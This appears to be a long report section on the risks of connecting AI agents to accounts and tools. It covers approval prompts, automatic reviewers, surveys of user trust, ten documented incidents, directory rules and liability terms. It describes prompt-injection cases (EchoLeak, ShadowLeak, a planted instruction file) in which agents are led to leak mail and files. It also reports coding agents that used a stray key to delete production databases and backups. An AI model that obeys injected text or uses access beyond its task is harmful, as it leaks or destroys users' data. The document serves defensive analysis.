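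Users can't see some harms in an approval prompt, however well they know the service. Hossain and colleagues give an example much like the invoice errand. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. Some steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted, and the file has an ordinary name. The request is wrong only because of the earlier copying, which a normal approval prompt doesn't show.

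When an agent has several connections, a prompt usually describes only one tool in one service, so the user has to remember or look up where the data came from. Hossain's fullest prompt included this information, but participants still approved 22 of 80 requests where the harm depended on earlier steps. When the link to those earlier steps ran through several intermediate files, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with the fullest prompt and 7 of 30 with the plain log, though these numbers are small.

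One response is to ask people to approve fewer, better-chosen actions. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he uses Auto mode in every session but has set it not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. This saves his attention for actions that he can easily understand but couldn't undo.

### Letting a model do the reviewing

OpenAI released Auto-review, its equivalent of Auto mode, for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox and must request permission for anything outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the feature leaves those limits unchanged and only replaces the person who answers the requests with a separate agent. This reviewer considers what the user asked for, the security rules and the action's likely effect. OpenAI keeps the two agents separate because the one doing the task is under pressure to treat a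 refusal as another obstacle to get around.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI illustrate the effect with 10,000 Codex actions from the company's own use. Codex ran 9,280 inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user faced three decisions instead of 720.

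In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone too far without being attacked, such as transferring data or weakening security settings. It refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. OpenAI ran these tests itself, using coding work. Its launch announcement for ChatGPT Work says Auto-review now also covers important actions in connected tools, but the published figures don't show how well it judges actions involving email or shared files.

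Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and say that testers misled it into approving commands. Independent research has also found that automatic review misses some actions it should stop.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026) accepts the main conclusion of Anthropic's study. He agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but he notes that Auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that no attack in a commissioned test got past Auto mode. He would prefer a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. With fewer connectors for each task, users would also have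 less to review.

OpenAI's security whitepaper states that write actions by custom connectors "always require explicit user confirmation". For other apps, administrators can choose a looser setting. The stricter rule makes sense for connectors that OpenAI hasn't vetted, and it prevents them from changing data while nobody is watching. But it relies on users to judge tools from developers they may know nothing about. Custom connectors can also display their own buttons and forms inside the chat, and OpenAI warns that misleading ones could encourage users to do something unsafe. Besides user confirmation, OpenAI has other protections, including checks on write actions and a block on known malicious sites.

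### What people understand and what they will connect

Even professionals may overestimate how well they understand their agents. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but 63% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. In the interviews, where people had to explain their answers, almost half described only partial understanding or none.

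Among the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. The true figures may be worse, because people can't report lapses they don't notice. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), based on a study of 12 people's everyday AI use and an experiment with 36 people writing code, reports that lapses in oversight often happen without the user noticing.

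In Salerno's survey, about 59% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, and 62% said the same of sensitive data. Nearly all (98%) were more comfortable with read-only access. This helps prevent deletions but does less to prevent leaks, because a read-only mailbox still supplies two parts of the lethal trifecta.

The public is similarly wary of giving AI access to bank accounts. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, an April 2026 survey of 5,026 UK consumers for the country's financial regulator, 13% said they would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, and 70% said they would not. Among people who already used AI, 18% were willing.

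In the same survey, 36% of respondents said they would use an AI service that only made recommendations, 30% one that asked permission before each action, and 20% one that acted alone within limits they had set. The last figure was 16% when the service could move money between accounts. People were therefore more willing to let an AI act if it asked permission each time, although the experiments suggest that this protects them less than they might expect.

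Far fewer people had connected anything. About 15% of the sample used AI for tasks such as budgeting or reviewing investments, and 14% of those, or about 2% of everyone surveyed, had given it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software.

EY's global *AI Sentiment Study* (2026) found a much higher figure, with 11% of people saying they let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks without intervention. The countries and questions differ, and some people may have been thinking of automatic features in their bank's own app. In the United States, YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* found that 28% would definitely or probably let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, which was among the most widely accepted tasks in the poll.

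People also misjudge their options for complaining if something goes wrong. The FCA survey asked what someone could do after getting bad investment advice from a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT. Only 40% knew there was no formal way to complain. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 41% believed they could take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service or that the firm would have to consider their complaint, compared with 21% of the whole sample.

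## Reported incidents and demonstrated flaws

Approval prompts don't help when nothing the agent does requires approval. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several flaws in real products that leaked data while the agent was only reading and answering questions. In other cases, the agent worked as intended, but the connector's developer had made a mistake or lost control of its keys.

Ten cases have enough public detail to compare. Five began with an agent reading hostile text, three with a fault or theft on the connector's side, and two with the agent's own mistake. The cases can also be compared by whether the same thing would have happened if the user had linked only the one service involved.

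### Hostile text that a connected agent read

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can read the emails and files that its user can open. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal data from these emails and files by sending one email. The victim didn't need to open the email or click on anything (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). When the victim next asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could read the attacker's email along with internal documents and follow the attacker's instructions. It then put confidential details into its answer in a form that the victim's app automatically sent to the attacker.

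Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported it, and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, although the attack was a test by researchers on a real product. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

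Copilot had no tool for sending email by itself, so a user checking its write tools would have seen no obvious way for data to leave. Three safeguards also failed, including a filter built to catch injected instructions. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside emails apart from internal documents in the model's context. Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, though Copilot may then miss information the user wanted.

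The same research team, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more flaws in Copilot on 3 December 2026. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each attack again started with an email the victim didn't have to open. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, stolen data could leave through an image, a document that Copilot created, or code that Copilot ran in a sandbox meant to have no network access.

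Cato knew of no victims. Microsoft fixed the code flaw, which it rated critical, in September. It fixed the other two in mid-November, roughly 12 to 16 weeks after Cato reported them.

Copilot already had access to email, but between the two reports Microsoft added abilities such as writing files and running code, and each created another way for data to leak. A company could therefore have become more exposed without connecting anything new to Copilot.

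Varonis, another security company, found two more flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products in 2026. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* (2026) describes SearchLeak, which could expose emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a link to Microsoft's own website. The other, CoSnitch, used malicious links and planted false entries in Copilot's memory. Microsoft has patched it, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Four sets of findings in 18 months may mean that Copilot is unusually weak, or that it gets more attention from researchers because so many large companies use it.

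#### Two leaks from ChatGPT's deep research

ShadowLeak was a flaw in deep research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers material for a report. It arose when a user had connected Gmail to the agent, which could also browse the web. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive information and send it out in a web request. Researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

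ShadowLeak has no known victims, but an attack could have gone unnoticed. The web request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its employees' computers might have seen nothing unusual.

*How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a leak in 2025 that required two connections. The blog's researcher linked ChatGPT to Linear, a project tracker, and to a custom MCP server that recorded whatever ChatGPT sent it. The researcher planted instructions in Linear tickets and, in another test, in the custom server's tool description, then asked ChatGPT for a table of open issues. ChatGPT put login details from several tickets into a single search query and sent it to the custom server.

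The researcher used only their own test accounts, so nobody lost anything. At the time, OpenAI accepted custom connectors for deep research only if they offered exactly two tools, search and fetch. The agent therefore couldn't change or delete data through them, but it could still leak data in a search query. According to the blog, the leak results from how the feature works, since deep research is supposed to use what it finds in one source to search another. The blog recommends against enabling a sensitive source and an untrusted one for the same research task.

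ChatGPT had first asked whether to search both sources. A user who said yes would probably have thought they were choosing where to search, not which company could see the contents of the tickets.

In the same test, ChatGPT also read a forgotten instruction in a Linear ticket, which the researcher had written earlier to test Devin, a coding agent. ChatGPT then seemed to start looking for a Slack tool to post a message. If it had found one that could post, colleagues might have received an unintended message.

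#### Instructions in a Downloads folder

Another case of hostile text involved a coding agent with access to local files and a terminal. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes a malicious instruction file that the company found in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents read such files when they start work in a folder, because developers use them to explain how a project is organised. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it led the agent to try to install a known malicious package.

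The attack targeted a real user, but Forever's software blocked the installation before any of the attacker's code ran. When Forever tested the file on an isolated machine, Codex followed its instructions and ran the attacker's code. Forever also reproduced the attack on Claude Code, and warns that an attacker could steal the agent's own login token this way.

Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Forever showed that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, so the customer's file could plausibly have arrived that way.

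A vendor could make its agent ask before it trusts instructions in a folder that any website can write to. Forever therefore overstates its case in saying that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, on the grounds that an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is doing what its developers intended. Users can also start the agent in a folder of its own, as Anthropic already advises for Cowork.

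Forever's figures on how many people are exposed are hard to use. In one place it reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. In another it makes the much weaker claim that half of the companies it measured had employees using such agents at all. Companies that buy protection for agents are also likely to use agents more than most companies do.

### Faults and theft on the connector's side

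Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could reach their Asana data from AI apps. A bug in Asana's code could show one organisation's data to people in another. Asana found the bug on 4 June, and UpGuard (2025) reports that it seems to have been there since the release, so the data was exposed for up to five weeks.

The Asana bug affected about 1,000 customers and put data at risk, including tasks, comments and uploaded files, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). There is no sign that anybody misused the bug or looked at another company's data. Lyons reported for The Register that Asana fixed the code and kept the server offline from 5 to 17 June. Customers then had to reconnect by hand, and Asana asked them to delete any data that wasn't theirs.

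A faulty server caused this incident, with no attacker, hostile email or error by the AI models involved. Even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have received the same data. Customers couldn't have prevented it with stricter approval settings either, because a request to read tasks looks normal whichever company's tasks the server returns.

The Postmark case was deliberate. Postmark is a service companies use to send automated email. In 2025 a developer unconnected to the company published a package called postmark-mcp on NPM, the public source of JavaScript packages. People installed it as a local MCP server so that their agents could send email through Postmark. Koi Security, the company that exposed it that September, found that the first fifteen versions worked as expected, but the sixteenth also sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer.

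The package stole emails from real users, though nobody has published a reliable count. The developer removed it from NPM after Koi discovered the theft. That stopped new installations, but existing ones kept copying emails until users uninstalled the package.

An approval prompt would have shown the user an ordinary email to the right person, because the server's code, not the agent's call, added the extra copy. A review at installation would have found nothing wrong with the early versions. The incident is the clearest known example of harmful connector drift, and it required no change to the tool's name, inputs or permission scopes.

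#### What stolen tokens can open

Drift, a chat assistant for company websites, belongs to the sales-software firm Salesloft. Many companies linked it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. In 2025 thieves stole Drift's tokens for those links and used them to get into the companies' Salesforce accounts.

SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the theft to the criminal group ShinyHunters and describes similar thefts from two other vendors, Gainsight and Klue. The whole campaign lasted a year and had up to 700 victims. That total covers more than the Drift theft, because it also includes people whom the group tricked into authorising a malicious application.

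The thieves used genuine tokens, so their requests looked like normal traffic. Salesforce itself had no flaw, according to Microsoft. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens in August 2025, and Microsoft has since improved its tools for spotting suspicious behaviour by connected apps.

The thieves needed only the tokens and didn't have to fool an AI model. A customer with just one connected app could still have lost its records. A vendor with many customers holds many tokens in one place, so in this kind of attack the number of customers linked to a vendor matters more to the thieves than the number of links each customer has.

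The Klue theft shows that the method still worked a year later. Klue, which collects information about business competitors, noticed unauthorised activity on 12 June 2026. Millward (2026) reported in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* that the intruder reached data in Salesforce and other sales platforms that customers had linked to Klue. Customers with several linked platforms could therefore have lost more than those with one. According to Poireault (2026) in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, the victims included at least five cybersecurity firms, whose expertise did not protect them from a supplier's breach.

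Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported in November that hackers were also stealing AI access tokens to use models at someone else's expense. A breach at OpenCode, a coding agent, may have exposed the AI model keys of 1.4% of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). These keys differ from connector tokens because a thief can use them to run up the owner's bill but not to open the owner's mailbox.

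Faults can also lie in the software between the agent and the accounts. In July 2026 The Next Web reported that Manifold Security had found a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension. Another extension in the same browser could start some of Claude's built-in tasks as if the user had clicked on them, and so have Claude read Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold had told Anthropic in May and found that the flaw still worked eight releases later. The other extension wasn't connected to Claude, so few people would think to count it when assessing their risk.

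### An agent's own mistakes

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database that a startup called PocketOS ran its business on. The agent, Cursor using one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, was working on a routine task in the company's code. It came across an access key in the code, used it to reach the database, and deleted the database and its backups, according to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026).

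The incident caused actual harm, although no outsider had planted an instruction. Nobody had deliberately linked the database to the agent. The agent had access through the key, and that access wouldn't have appeared on any list of connectors. The practical remedy is to keep such keys out of files that an agent can read, and to store backups where the same key can't be used to delete them.

Three months later a developer lost data when Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("Database destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that backups restored only part of the data and points to the agent's unlimited rights. Deleting a test database is normal for a programmer, so the command may have looked harmless. The developer could have prevented the loss by giving the agent access only to the test database.

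These mistakes happen too fast for a user watching the screen to stop them. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) reports that the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted that many of a developer's files in that time in September 2026. Protection has to come from limits on access or a check on the command before the first deletion, or from a backup afterwards.

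A Swedish television case from October 2026 is less certain, so it isn't among the ten. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to a production server had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*. The backup system had failed, and the editors had to recut the season from the raw footage. TV4, which commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Both accounts could be partly right, since someone decided what the agent could access on that server.

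### Would one connection have been enough?

The answer depends on what counts as one connection. In the table, everything a user links in a single step counts as one connection, so Microsoft 365 counts once although it includes mail, files and a calendar. Features that come with the agent, such as web browsing or a terminal, don't count.

| Case | What was within reach | Outcome | Would one connection have been enough? |
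|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Microsoft 365 | Demonstration | Yes |
| ReLeak, 2026 | Microsoft 365 | Demonstration | Yes |
| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Gmail and the web | Demonstration | Yes |
| Deep research and Linear, 2025 | Linear and a custom server | Demonstration | No |
| Downloads folder, 2026 | Local files and a terminal | Real attack, blocked | Yes, or even none |
| Asana, 2025 | Asana | Exposure, no known misuse | Yes |
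| Postmark package, 2025 | Outgoing email | Theft of emails | Yes |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Salesforce | Theft of customer records | Yes |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Code, and a database through a stray key | Loss of database and backups | Yes, or even none |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | A production database | Partial loss of data | Yes |

Nine of the ten cases needed at most one connection. The exception was the Linear leak, which needed a second connector, a custom server, to receive the data. The result doesn't depend much on how connections are counted. If web browsing counts as a connection, ShadowLeak also needed two, which leaves eight cases that needed at most one. Counting Microsoft 365 as several services doesn't change the result for EchoLeak, because the mailbox alone would have been enough.

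Willison (2025) discusses a demonstrated attack on the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes software for support teams. An outsider submits a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee has an agent process the ticket, the agent acts with the employee's rights and can copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. Willison identifies this as another case of the lethal trifecta, with the ticket system supplying all three parts.

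More connections could still have increased several of the losses. A successful EchoLeak attack could reach any data Copilot could read for that user, and each platform linked to Klue added its own records to those at risk. More connectors would have made no difference in the Asana and Postmark cases, because each fault affected only the data that passed through one server.

More of these cases depended on an agent's built-in abilities than on a second connector. ShadowLeak needed web browsing, one of the ReLeak flaws needed code that Copilot could run, and the attack in the Downloads folder needed an agent that could install software. A count of connected apps would not include any of these abilities.

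None of the five cases that began with hostile text (prompt injection) has a known victim. Of the other five, four led to a real theft or loss and one to an exposure. In this small set, stolen tokens, a dishonest developer and agents with too much access caused the damage, although prompt injection gets much of the attention.

### What case reports cannot show

The tally can't show how much risk each extra connector adds, because nobody knows how many connectors the unaffected users had. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 agents with one or two connectors each have a 1% chance of an incident, and 100 agents with twenty connectors each have a 4% chance. On average, the first group would have nine incidents and the second would have four, so most reports would come from the safer group.

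The total number of incidents is also hard to interpret. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. More than 5 million people were using Codex alone every week by July 2026, so if all 188 cases had happened to Codex users in a single week, they would have affected about one user in 27,000. The reported rate is even lower because the cases cover many products and a longer period. But most people who lose a folder to an agent probably don't report it publicly, so the true number of accidents could be hundreds of times higher. The collection shows what kinds of damage agents can do, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

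Security companies also choose which findings to publish, and they have little reason to report their researchers' failed attacks on agents. Cato, Forever and Cyera all sell products that protect against the problems they describe. That doesn't make their findings false, and Microsoft confirmed Cato's by fixing the flaws it reported.

Researchers' choice of targets probably affects the tally too. A researcher who finds a flaw in Copilot can report it to Microsoft, which can confirm it, give it an official number and fix it. When data leaks between two companies' connectors, neither company is clearly responsible. Each developer can reasonably reply that its own server works correctly, and the flaw may never be officially recorded. Flaws that need two or more connectors could therefore be more common than their share of the tally, which is one case in ten.

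Demonstrations prove only that something was possible in a particular product on a particular date, often with settings that the researchers chose. Microsoft had fixed all three ReLeak flaws before Cato published them, so a Copilot user who read about them in December was no longer exposed to them. But the absence of known victims doesn't prove that there were none, since attacks such as EchoLeak and ShadowLeak leave the victim little to notice.

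News reports about agents' mistakes can get basic facts wrong. Mallett's article describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but Cursor is a separate product that was running one of Anthropic's models, so a reader could blame the wrong company's safeguards. Reports also often quote the agent's confession, as in the PocketOS and Opus 5 cases. A model produces a confession the same way it produces other text, by continuing from what is in its context, which by then includes messages from an upset user and evidence of a missing database. The server's logs are much better evidence of what the agent did and which permission allowed it.

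## What vendors check and what is left to users

The dishonest Postmark package reached people through NPM, where no AI company reviewed it. A connector in the ChatGPT or Claude directory has to pass some checks before it is listed, but those checks cover only part of what can go wrong. The companies' terms leave most of the remaining risk with the user.

### Getting into a directory

OpenAI opened its directory to outside developers in December 2025. It rejects submissions from developers who haven't verified the personal or business name they want to publish under, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. Developers must also verify the domain where the server runs. Anthropic lets anyone on a paid Claude plan submit a connector, except that on Team and Enterprise plans only an owner can. It doesn't ask for technical proof of domain ownership.

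Both companies have rules against connectors from developers unrelated to the service being connected. Anthropic's directory policy requires developers to confirm that they own or control the services their software connects to. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* rule out plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to someone else's service. Either rule would have excluded the Postmark package, whose developer was not affiliated with Postmark. OpenAI's rule is probably easier to enforce because its reviewers already know who the developer is.

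Anthropic automatically scans each new connector and lists it as "Community" by default. It then automatically selects listings that seem highly useful to Claude users for a closer review, in which reviewers test whether each tool works. Developers can't apply for this review. Connectors that pass become "Verified". A specialised connector may therefore stay "Community" because few people need it, even if it is as secure as a Verified one.

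Anthropic warns that verification isn't a security audit, but in one version of *Connector verification* it writes that it has reviewed Verified connectors "for quality and security". Someone who read only that version could reasonably expect the review to cover more than whether the tools work.

OpenAI may scan a submission automatically or review it by hand. The developer supplies a demo account with sample data, test requests and the expected answers. Common reasons for rejection include a login that fails, a wrong answer, a tool label that doesn't match what the tool does, and personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention. In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reports a fourth rejection of the same app after waiting one to two weeks each time. That developer's complaints concern tool labels and the list of websites the app may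 contact, not flaws in the server.

| | ChatGPT directory | Claude directory |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can submit** | A person or company with a verified name and domain | Anyone on a paid plan; an owner on Team and Enterprise |
| **Check before listing** | Automated scan or manual review | Automated scan |
| **Test of every tool** | Not promised | Verified connectors only |
| **Data a connector must not collect** | Card data, health records, government ID numbers, passwords | Anything its function doesn't need; Claude's memory, chat history or the user's files |
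| **Moving money** | Forbidden, with exceptions | Forbidden without Anthropic's written permission |
| **Vendor's duty to monitor listings** | None | None |

Both companies test a connector by using it, but the developer keeps control of the server. A server that works properly with a reviewer's demo account could still handle a customer's data differently.

The directories also define risky actions differently. MCP reserves the destructive label for tools that can delete or overwrite data. OpenAI tells developers to also apply it to tools that irreversibly send messages or make transactions. A correctly labelled "send email" tool is therefore marked destructive in ChatGPT's directory but may not be in Claude's. OpenAI's definition is more useful for deciding when a client should interrupt the user.

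Some of the bans have exceptions. OpenAI forbids plugins that execute investment trades, but according to its *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, certain plugins let adults with US accounts review and confirm trades. The financial company carries out each trade, which needs its own confirmation even if the user has chosen "Allow all actions". OpenAI also bars plugins from processing protected health information, but it offers one for Epic, a system that hospitals use for patient records. An administrator has to configure that plugin. Users therefore can't assume from the general rules that no ChatGPT plugin handles money or medical data.

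Other rules address the attacks in which one app influences another. Both companies forbid hidden instructions and any tool description that steers the model towards or away from other connectors. Wang and colleagues' malicious travel app would have broken these rules, which gives OpenAI grounds to remove such an app, but only after someone notices it.

### Who bears a loss

Suppose a user asks Claude to fill an Instacart basket, and Claude adds 24 bottles of olive oil instead of two. The user checks out without noticing, and the shop won't take the bottles back.

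Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users are responsible for all actions Claude takes, and they use outside integrations at their own risk. Anthropic limits its liability to $100 or the user's last six months of fees, whichever is greater, so the limit for someone paying $20 a month is $120. Anthropic also tells users not to rely on Claude's actions without checking them independently.

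Instacart also puts the risk of connecting an outside automated system on the user. In the same clause, quoted by the terms-of-service tracker ConductAtlas, Instacart warns that "such tools may introduce errors and act inconsistently with your intent". Unless the shop chooses to cover the loss or consumer law helps, the user pays for the mistake.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) similarly hold users "solely responsible" for the actions they take through apps. OpenAI also says that it neither develops nor verifies third-party apps, although it reviews those in its directory, so passing that review doesn't mean that OpenAI vouches for an app.

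A newer section on dots and other agent features makes users responsible for what the agent does and shares, including purchases, and for supervising it as closely as the possible consequences require. Users must also monitor their accounts and report payment errors promptly to the bank or payment company. ConductAtlas dates these duties to 30 September 2026, the month OpenAI introduced dots. They are a poor fit for a product that looks for work by itself and acts while the user is busy or asleep, because the user can set limits beforehand and check the results afterwards but can't supervise each step.

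Connector developers also have contracts with the AI companies. Under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), a developer is solely responsible for its app and must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over it. Anthropic requires a similar promise. These contracts protect OpenAI and Anthropic from the developer's mistakes but give users no right to compensation. A user seeking money from the developer has to rely on the developer's own terms or on the law.

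In a clause that ConductAtlas quotes, Anthropic tells users to make sure they have the authority to give Claude access to a service and that doing so doesn't break any confidentiality obligations. An employee who links a company mailbox without permission could therefore have to answer to their employer if its contents leak.

Google and Microsoft offer consumers no stronger promises. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compares the general consumer terms of Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as of November 2025. All six companies disclaimed any assurance about accuracy or performance, for both free and paying users, and could change the service without notice. The comparison doesn't show how Google or Microsoft reviews connectors.

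Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, because they make people responsible for a system whose workings they can't see or control. The argument seems even stronger for agents, because a user can read a chatbot's answer before relying on it but may learn what an agent has done only afterwards. A court would still have to decide whether a particular clause is unfair. Anthropic acknowledges in its terms that some countries don't allow all of its limits on liability.

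The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may help users recover some losses. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and doesn't let companies exclude their liability by contract. It covers the destruction of data that people don't use professionally, so a defective agent that erased someone's family photos could lead to a claim. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, or a leak of private messages by itself. The user would also have to show that the product was defective, and one bad decision by an agent may not prove that.

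### Controls for companies and for individuals

Business administrators can restrict an agent in ways that individual users mostly can't. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes many of these controls.

| | Business administrator | Individual user |
|---|---|---|
| **Turn off a single action** | Yes, for many connectors | Claude: yes, with "Blocked". ChatGPT: settings only decide when it asks |
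| **Decide on tools the developer adds later** | ChatGPT: allow all, only those that read, or none | No equivalent in ChatGPT's permission settings |
| **Exclude some content in an account** | ChatGPT Enterprise: certain shared drives, SharePoint sites, Teams groups or labelled emails | The agent can reach whatever the account and its scopes allow |
| **Keep records** | Activity monitoring for Claude Cowork; app records on eligible ChatGPT plans | Mainly the conversation itself |
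| **Use of app data to train ChatGPT** | Off by default | Allowed if "Improve the model for everyone" is on |

Administrators can also limit network access. Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation* explains how companies can use OpenTelemetry, a common format for software records, to track what Cowork does across the organisation. These records help an investigator find out which account the agent used and what it changed, though they can't undo a bad action.

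Small companies don't get all of this. Most new apps are off by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, but apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business, which also lacks separate rules for different roles. The same defaults apply to Google Drive's combined actions for documents, spreadsheets and slides. A five-person firm that never opens the admin settings may therefore give its agents nearly as much access as an individual would.

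Individuals have no IT department to check their settings, and they can also remove more safeguards. ChatGPT sometimes offers people with personal accounts an "Always allow" button that turns off permission prompts for an app's supported actions. OpenAI doesn't offer that button to members of managed workspaces.

Enterprise controls have gaps too. In Google Drive, an administrator can block a whole shared drive but not a single folder or file. Another control can block emails that have a sensitivity label, but it doesn't check attachments for labels. Companies can ask OpenAI to stop staff from linking work accounts to personal ChatGPT accounts, but existing connections stay active.

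Dartmouth College assesses each Claude connector as a new data flow. Once it has approved one, other users can install it without another review unless the app's scope changes. This saves a lot of repeated work, but it may miss later changes to a connector that don't alter its scope, as well as connectors that are unsafe only in combination.

### Where platform owners, vendors and critics stand

Apple has warned that AI agents make it riskier to give an app Full Disk Access, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Warns AI Agents Make This Powerful Mac Permission Riskier* (2026). This Mac setting lets an app read nearly everything on the disk, including other apps' mail, messages and backups. An agent with this access can reach more private data than many sets of connectors would offer, and the permission won't appear in a list of connected services. If someone gave their terminal app Full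 Disk Access, even years ago, a coding agent that runs in that terminal will generally have it too.

Governments have started to give advice too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully prevented, and advised developers to limit what a misled model can do. The US National Security Agency published guidance on MCP in May 2026.

AI vendors generally consider connectors safer than a browser for the same task, because a connector's tools and scopes limit the agent more than a signed-in website does. The Gray Swan results support this view, since Fable 5.1 resisted attacks better when it used ordinary tools than when it controlled the screen.

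This argument is weaker when a connector's permissions are broad. For Google apps such as Gmail, users must either grant everything ChatGPT requests or leave the app unconnected. OpenAI suggests choosing fewer apps as the alternative.

The campaign group Privacy International agrees with vendors that MCP is a good way to standardise connections and that it keeps login details separate. It objects mainly that companies sell agents on their ability to act in people's accounts before settling who bears the risk. It quotes warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic that advise users to monitor the agent, and argues that people need more than settings and warnings in documentation. OpenAI has since made supervision a condition of using its agents, which strengthens this complaint.

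Some security researchers want fewer connections, or at least stricter separation between them. Willison prefers to limit what agents can reach rather than rely on filters, and Embrace The Red advises keeping sensitive and untrusted sources apart. Meta's Rule of Two is less strict because it allows a risky combination if a person supervises.

Vendors and critics differ partly because they compare connectors with different alternatives. A vendor compares a mail connector with an agent clicking through the same mailbox in Chrome, and the connector is usually safer, while a critic compares it with an agent that has no access to the mailbox. Someone who wants help with email every day will care more about the vendor's comparison, but the critic's should matter more to someone who linked a mailbox last spring to find one invoice.

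### What a user can do

Linking fewer accounts reduces risk most when the user leaves out the sensitive ones. An agent can't leak or delete data it has no access to, and the data exposed in EchoLeak and the Klue theft depended on what the victims had connected. But nine of the ten incidents compared earlier needed at most one connection, so removing a recipe app while keeping a mailbox does little to protect the user. For a single job, the user can often attach the file to the conversation instead of linking the account.

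The choice of account also matters. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* advises linking one that already has access to the information the task needs. A user can go further by creating a second Google account, sharing one folder with it, and linking only that account. The agent then has that account's rights, so even if a prompt injection succeeds, an attacker can't open the rest of the user's Drive through the connector. Setup takes a few minutes, and the protection doesn't depend on the user noticing a bad request later.

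Read-only access protects well against deleted and overwritten files. The strongest option is a connector with no write tools. In Claude, users can also set individual write tools to "Blocked". ChatGPT's "Allow read actions" setting is weaker, because ChatGPT can still ask to make a change and the user may agree. In the approval experiments, people accepted many of the harmful requests they saw, so blocking an action is better than planning to refuse it. Read-only access does much less against leaks, as the Linear test showed.

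In AgentDojo's experiments, removing unneeded tools stopped most of the attacks that had worked on GPT-4o, which supports the advice to keep sensitive accounts out of sessions that read outside content. The benefit is probably smaller with newer models, but the precaution is little trouble when the task doesn't need the account.

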